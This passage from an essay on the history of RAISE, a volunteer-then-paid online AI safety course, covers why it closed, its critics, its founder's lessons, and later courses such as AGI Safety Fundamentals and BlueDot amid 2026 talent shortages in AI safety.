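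- **Iterated distillation and amplification** is a proposal for making AI systems more capable while keeping their aims in line with a person's. A person works with several copies of an AI assistant to do better than either could alone, developers train a new assistant to imitate the result, and the process repeats. ("Distillation" here means training the new assistant and has nothing to do with rewriting papers.) RAISE took most of this series from articles by Paul Christiano, the researcher behind the idea.

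According to the list of posts by RAISE, the eight lessons on inverse reinforcement learning came out between 4 March and 22 April, and the other series ran from 7 to 28 March. A year earlier, the volunteers had needed three months for one lesson. The paid team was much faster, even allowing for the material it had prepared before the launch and the articles by Christiano that it could adapt.

The lessons attracted little discussion on LessWrong. The post for the first lesson on inverse reinforcement learning received 20 points and the post for the last received 2. All eight posts together drew four comments. The posts only linked to the course platform, so the figures are a better measure of interest on the forum than of how many people were studying.

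Neither series was about corrigibility, which the volunteers had spent most of their effort on. RAISE's February 2019 announcement still listed it as a topic for the main course but gave no date for it.

The team planned to spend the next few months testing and improving what it had published. It invited students to join a panel and describe in detail where the lessons confused them, much as the testers had done in the lecture room before RAISE switched to the lightboard.

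## Why did RAISE close, and were its critics right?

In April 2019, about two months after the launch, RAISE ran a trial to test whether people learned from the course. RAISE had expected to spend months on testing, but a funder wanted results within one month. The trial did not produce a positive result. The team blamed the trial's design, because few people took part, their results varied widely, and nobody had tested their knowledge before they began.

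A test at the end of a course measures both what students learned from it and what they already knew. Comparing them with people who have not taken the course helps only if both groups are large enough for differences in earlier knowledge to even out. If a trial had ten people in each group, test scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, and the course added 10 points, the difference between the groups' averages would have a standard error of about 9 points, almost as large as the effect. Researchers would then find a statistically significant improvement less than one time in five. To find it four times in five, they would need about 64 people in each group. If they also tested everyone beforehand and compared each person's gain, about 26 in each group might be enough, assuming a correlation of 0.8 between the two scores.

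If RAISE's trial was anything like this, it would probably have found no effect even if the course worked well. The team thought that testing people beforehand would have been nearly impossible in the month it had. It also realised how little it knew about how people were using the course, mostly because its software was too immature to provide the data.

### Two refusals and a change of plan

After the launch, two funders turned RAISE down. A major AI safety research organisation, which asked Alfrink not to name it, declined to continue its "experimental funding", according to *RAISE post-mortem*. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), an effective altruism fund for work on long-term risks, declined a grant request. The research organisation may have been the funder that set the one-month deadline, but Alfrink never said so.

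Alfrink had been counting on people to see the course's value once it existed. He now asked an LTFF grantmaker what version of RAISE the fund would support.

In June 2019, RAISE reported the answer as follows. The grantmaker thought that improving the path into AI safety was important but hard, and that an online course, as the first idea that sounded good, would work only by luck. The grantmaker also thought somebody should consider the bigger picture first. The team concluded that it had been wrong to assume that funders wanted concrete results. It planned to stop developing the course and spend the next year on research and consulting. It had counted 30 organisations involved in AI safety, some of which had never heard of each other, and it thought EA lacked a "management layer" to coordinate them. RAISE planned to advise grantmakers, students and entrepreneurs, and to help research organisations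 recruit. It wanted to hire one or two more people, but could promise them only free housing at the EA Hotel.

The grantmaker, Oliver Habryka, replied that this was not a good summary of his views. He had advised the team to work out for itself what had to happen for AI to go well, and "very much not" to tell other people. One of his biggest concerns about the course had been that RAISE was telling people what to learn before it understood the problems. He thought the new plan might be even worse, since it would consist entirely of telling people what to do.

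The team first replied that it had meant the same thing. It took this back when another commenter pointed out that nobody could both agree with Habryka and make giving advice the goal.

Someone else in the discussion questioned Habryka's recommendation, doubting that anybody knew what had to happen for AI to go well, including people who had thought about it for years. Newcomers can't quickly test their theories on the subject, so a few short, concrete projects might have been better advice. Habryka answered that he mostly wanted the team to think about the question more than it had, which included learning the best existing theories from others.

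RAISE promised to revise the plan, but it stopped operating that same month. In the post-mortem, Alfrink described the funders' refusal more plainly than the June plan had. They had said, roughly, that they strongly agreed with the vision, but that "our core product sadly wasn't coming together". They had tentatively offered Alfrink a personal grant to step back and think about what AI safety needed, which he declined for career reasons. The LTFF did give a grant to Robert Miles, the course's lecturer, to continue making educational material, so it was evidently willing to fund other explanations of AI safety.

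Alfrink gave three reasons for quitting: the money had run out, the project no longer seemed as important, and he was tired. Leong (2019) gave a different reason in *Why were people skeptical about RAISE?*, a question posted on the EA Forum that September, saying that RAISE had shut down because its trial showed no significant improvement. The post-mortem does not mention the trial. A good result might have persuaded the research organisation to keep paying, so the trial may have mattered indirectly, but it seems unlikely to be the whole explanation.

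### The objections

Leong asked why some people had doubted the project's goal as well as its results. Habryka answered that the team did not appear to have experience in alignment research and lacked the technical background it was trying to teach. He thought this had led the team to "focus on the obvious things to teach" instead of the useful ones. Larks, another commenter, had notes from the time that described the team as inexperienced for such a difficult project and its roadmap as poorly calibrated.

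Alfrink's description of his starting position supports the critics. RAISE did have experts to ask, since researchers readily suggested topics, and the post-mortem thanks several of them by name. But a writer cannot learn from a list of topics which parts of a paper matter and which a student can skip. The objection fits the prerequisites track best, because logic and computability are obvious topics to teach, and fits the series on Paul Christiano's proposal less well. Habryka also said that the project had promise, that he had a broadly positive impression of Alfrink, and that few people had the skills to carry it out. So he was objecting to this team's attempt more than to the idea of a course.

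Peter McCluskey doubted the idea behind RAISE. He expected the most valuable contributions to AI safety to come from people who asked questions nobody had thought of, and considered this very hard to teach. To him, RAISE seemed to be training people to become typical MIRI researchers, when MIRI needed atypically good ones. Richard Ngo found this odd, since typical MIRI researchers were already very good compared with researchers in general. McCluskey explained that he meant people who were good enough to look like MIRI researchers but unlikely to be more productive than the average one. He did not expect MIRI to hire RAISE's graduates if it was good at choosing between applicants.

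McCluskey was probably right that a course cannot teach originality, but even original thinkers have to learn what others have tried, and a good course makes that quicker. The field also needed people other than original thinkers. In late 2025 MATS Research, which runs a training programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Organisations mostly wanted researchers who could quickly run experiments within an existing research programme. But most of the technical organisations expected people who open up new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more routine work. McCluskey's argument may therefore be stronger now than it was in 2019.

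Rohin Shah's objection was narrower. Shah was "all for" helping new people get up to speed, but less keen on courses in the mathematics they needed, because such courses already existed and mathematical knowledge was mostly much less useful than mathematical thinking. Knowing Pythagoras's theorem is an example of knowledge, while proving it from first principles takes thinking, as does working out without formulas that an extreme value affects an average more than a median. Shah allowed that MIRI's kind of work needed more mathematical knowledge, though probably still not much.

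This counts against the prerequisites track but not the main course. The track's lessons on methods of proof, though, came closer to what Shah valued.

The last objection came privately from an insider, who told the team that AI safety needed to grow in quality more than quantity. There was already a lot of low-quality research, the insider said, and lowering the bar for a research-level understanding would not help. This helped to persuade Alfrink that RAISE mattered less than he had thought. But the objection confuses making a given level of understanding easier to reach, which was RAISE's aim, with accepting a lower level. If more people reach that level, employers have more candidates to choose from, and the quality of those they hire should rise. The insider's conclusion follows only if employers cannot reliably tell good candidates from bad ones, or do not have the time to try.

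### Alfrink's lessons

Alfrink wrote the lessons in the post-mortem as advice to his former self. Besides warning about relying on volunteers and starting without capital, he advised having a proper plan for funding. He acknowledged that many people start projects hoping to find money along the way, and thought some unpaid work to prove themselves was fine, but said they should have long periods when they don't have to worry about money.

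He also recommended talking to insiders early. A fairly successful researcher had told him that spending an hour to influence someone's next 100 hours was probably worthwhile, if one important consideration could double the value of that work. Alfrink warned that insiders would feel like an opposing group, which would make them hard to respect. This may be the most useful of the lessons, because following it takes so little time. An hour's conversation in 2017 might have brought out Habryka's main concern, that RAISE was choosing what to teach before it understood the problems.

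Two of the lessons were more personal. Alfrink thought he had started RAISE partly out of a need to feel relevant, which he could have satisfied much more easily by organising meetups. He also offered an untested hypothesis that the best years of a career might have 100 times the impact of the median year, so it could be better to spend one's twenties preparing. He had first written "average" instead of "median", but a reader pointed out that this was impossible. Even if someone's entire impact falls within two years of a 50-year career, those years have only 25 times the average. By the time he wrote about these lessons, Alfrink had taken a job as a software developer at a Dutch state bank.

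### The course that used existing readings

In November 2021 Alfrink added a note to the top of the post-mortem about AGI Safety Fundamentals, a new course from Cambridge, England. He wrote that the course looked likely to succeed, and he was surprised that this had little to do with money, senior staff or time. Its organisers had simply used existing materials, which made the course "orders of magnitude easier" to produce. Alfrink was "honestly perplexed" that neither he nor anyone around him had thought of it.

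The team had come close to this, since the prerequisites track and the series on Christiano's proposal relied largely on existing texts. But it treated these as supplements to a course it would mostly write itself.

The Cambridge course grew out of a reading group that was losing newcomers because they could not follow the discussion. Ngo, who had questioned McCluskey's argument in 2019 and is thanked in the post-mortem for helping RAISE, offered to choose introductory readings. Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum* is public, and people can read it alone or with a group. After a small pilot, the organisers ran the course online in summer 2021 for 168 participants. Each week for seven weeks, participants read for about two hours and then met for an hour and a half in groups of about five, with a facilitator who knew the subject. They could then spend four weeks on their own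 project. About 120 of the 168 participants attended at least three quarters of the discussions.

RAISE had planned local study groups as an addition to its course, but the Cambridge course consisted of study groups. These groups also made better use of people with only a few hours to spare, because a facilitator needed two or three hours a week for about two months and, unlike RAISE's volunteer writers, was useful from the first meeting.

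However, the evidence that participants learned a lot is hardly better than RAISE's. At the end of the course, the organisers asked them how likely they were to pursue a career in AI safety, and how likely they had been before it. The average answer rose by 10%, but only 83 people responded, and they had to remember their earlier view. The course was a success in attendance and demand, but a funder who insisted on proof of learning within a month might have been disappointed again. Lens Academy, a new course with 20 students in its first group in 2026, complains that most AI safety courses still measure whether people have read an article, not whether they can explain it. Lens has an interest in criticising its competitors, but RAISE's trial was trying to answer the same question.

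Alfrink's explanation also leaves out much of what had changed since 2019. There was more to read, including Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, which came out a few months after RAISE closed, and Ngo's own 2020 introduction to the subject. More people could teach it, too. The organisers found 28 facilitators, more than half the number of people Alfrink thought were working in the whole field in 2017. They had expected about 50 applications and received more than 250, which they thought might be partly because the pandemic had kept so many people at home. They also had the money to send each applicant a free book, and for the next round they offered facilitators £800 each. Using existing readings was probably still the most important difference, because it let the organisers start a course within months and improve it each time. But a similar course in 2017 would have had fewer good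 readings, fewer facilitators and probably fewer students.

BlueDot Impact, founded in 2022, took over from the Cambridge group. According to BlueDot's *About us*, its first AI safety course had 400 participants, and by 2026 it had trained more than 10,000 people. It now has 20 staff and has raised $71 million, nearly all of it since the start of 2024, by which time the course was already popular. It also gives grants to people who want to change careers or start projects. These grants address the lack of security, a problem that RAISE's plan had left largely unsolved.

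BlueDot reports that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles" within six months. BlueDot itself decides which roles count, and many of its students would have looked for such work anyway, so the figure does not measure how much difference the courses made.

### Who is missing from the field now

In October 2026 Dewi Erwan, BlueDot's chief executive, put the number of people working full time to make AI go well at two to three thousand. BlueDot's *Startup studio* estimates about 2,000 in AI safety and calls for 100,000 by 2030. Both estimates are at least 40 times Alfrink's 50, but he was counting researchers, and they include people in policy and other work. A fairer comparison is a 2025 count of about 600 full-time workers in technical AI safety, which is still 12 times his figure.

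Alfrink's claim that the field lacked talent more than money still has supporters. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, wants to make its team of 35 many times larger. She can raise the money but cannot find the people, even with salaries of up to $503,000, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report.

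Plenty of people want to enter the field, though. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026, about as many as now work in the field. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. *New talent is coming to AI safety what happens next* describes an organisation that received 670 applications for one job, while other jobs stayed open for months. Its interviewees included professionals with decades of experience who struggled to get in because employers did not know how to judge work done outside the field.

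The MATS interviews help explain why there can be a shortage despite so many applicants. Organisations have too few senior researchers to supervise new ones, so they hire people who can work almost independently from the start. The hardest skill to teach is "research taste", the ability to pick promising questions and decide what to do first. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) looked at 69 jobs advertised by eight organisations in June and found that about four of them (6%) were open to people early in their careers. The sample is small and excludes the leading AI companies, but the result is consistent with the interviews.

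Some of the hardest jobs to fill are outside research. Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that train people for the field, report that research jobs often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while jobs for managers, organisers and other generalists may attract five or fewer. They also see smaller returns from extra researchers, especially outside the top 10%. They had a reason to stress this shortage, because they were announcing a programme for generalists. However, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reaches a similar conclusion from a wider range of sources.

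The insider's advice to RAISE, that the field needed quality more than quantity, was reasonable for an organisation that wanted to hire in 2019, but less so for a field that would need people to supervise thousands of newcomers a few years later. Today's main shortages seem to support the advice, because a course for beginners would do little about them. But senior researchers were once beginners, and someone who entered the field in 2019 would have had seven years of experience by 2026. The field may lack mentors now partly because so few people started then.

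Universities, which Alfrink had first hoped to win over, eventually took an interest in AI safety. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, recalls that until recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" and says that academia is "not hurting for students". This fits Alfrink's guess that students would choose AI safety once they came across it. But AI also became famous over the same years, and jobs and money followed, so exposure may not have been the main cause.

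Even so, most of the work has moved outside universities. AI companies and non-profits have more computing power than universities and can move faster, so they do a growing share of the research. The cautious people whom Alfrink expected universities to support now look to these organisations for fellowships and jobs. Some of the teaching takes place at universities, but students often organise it. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) is an eight-week reading group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with small weekly meetings, experienced facilitators and no homework.
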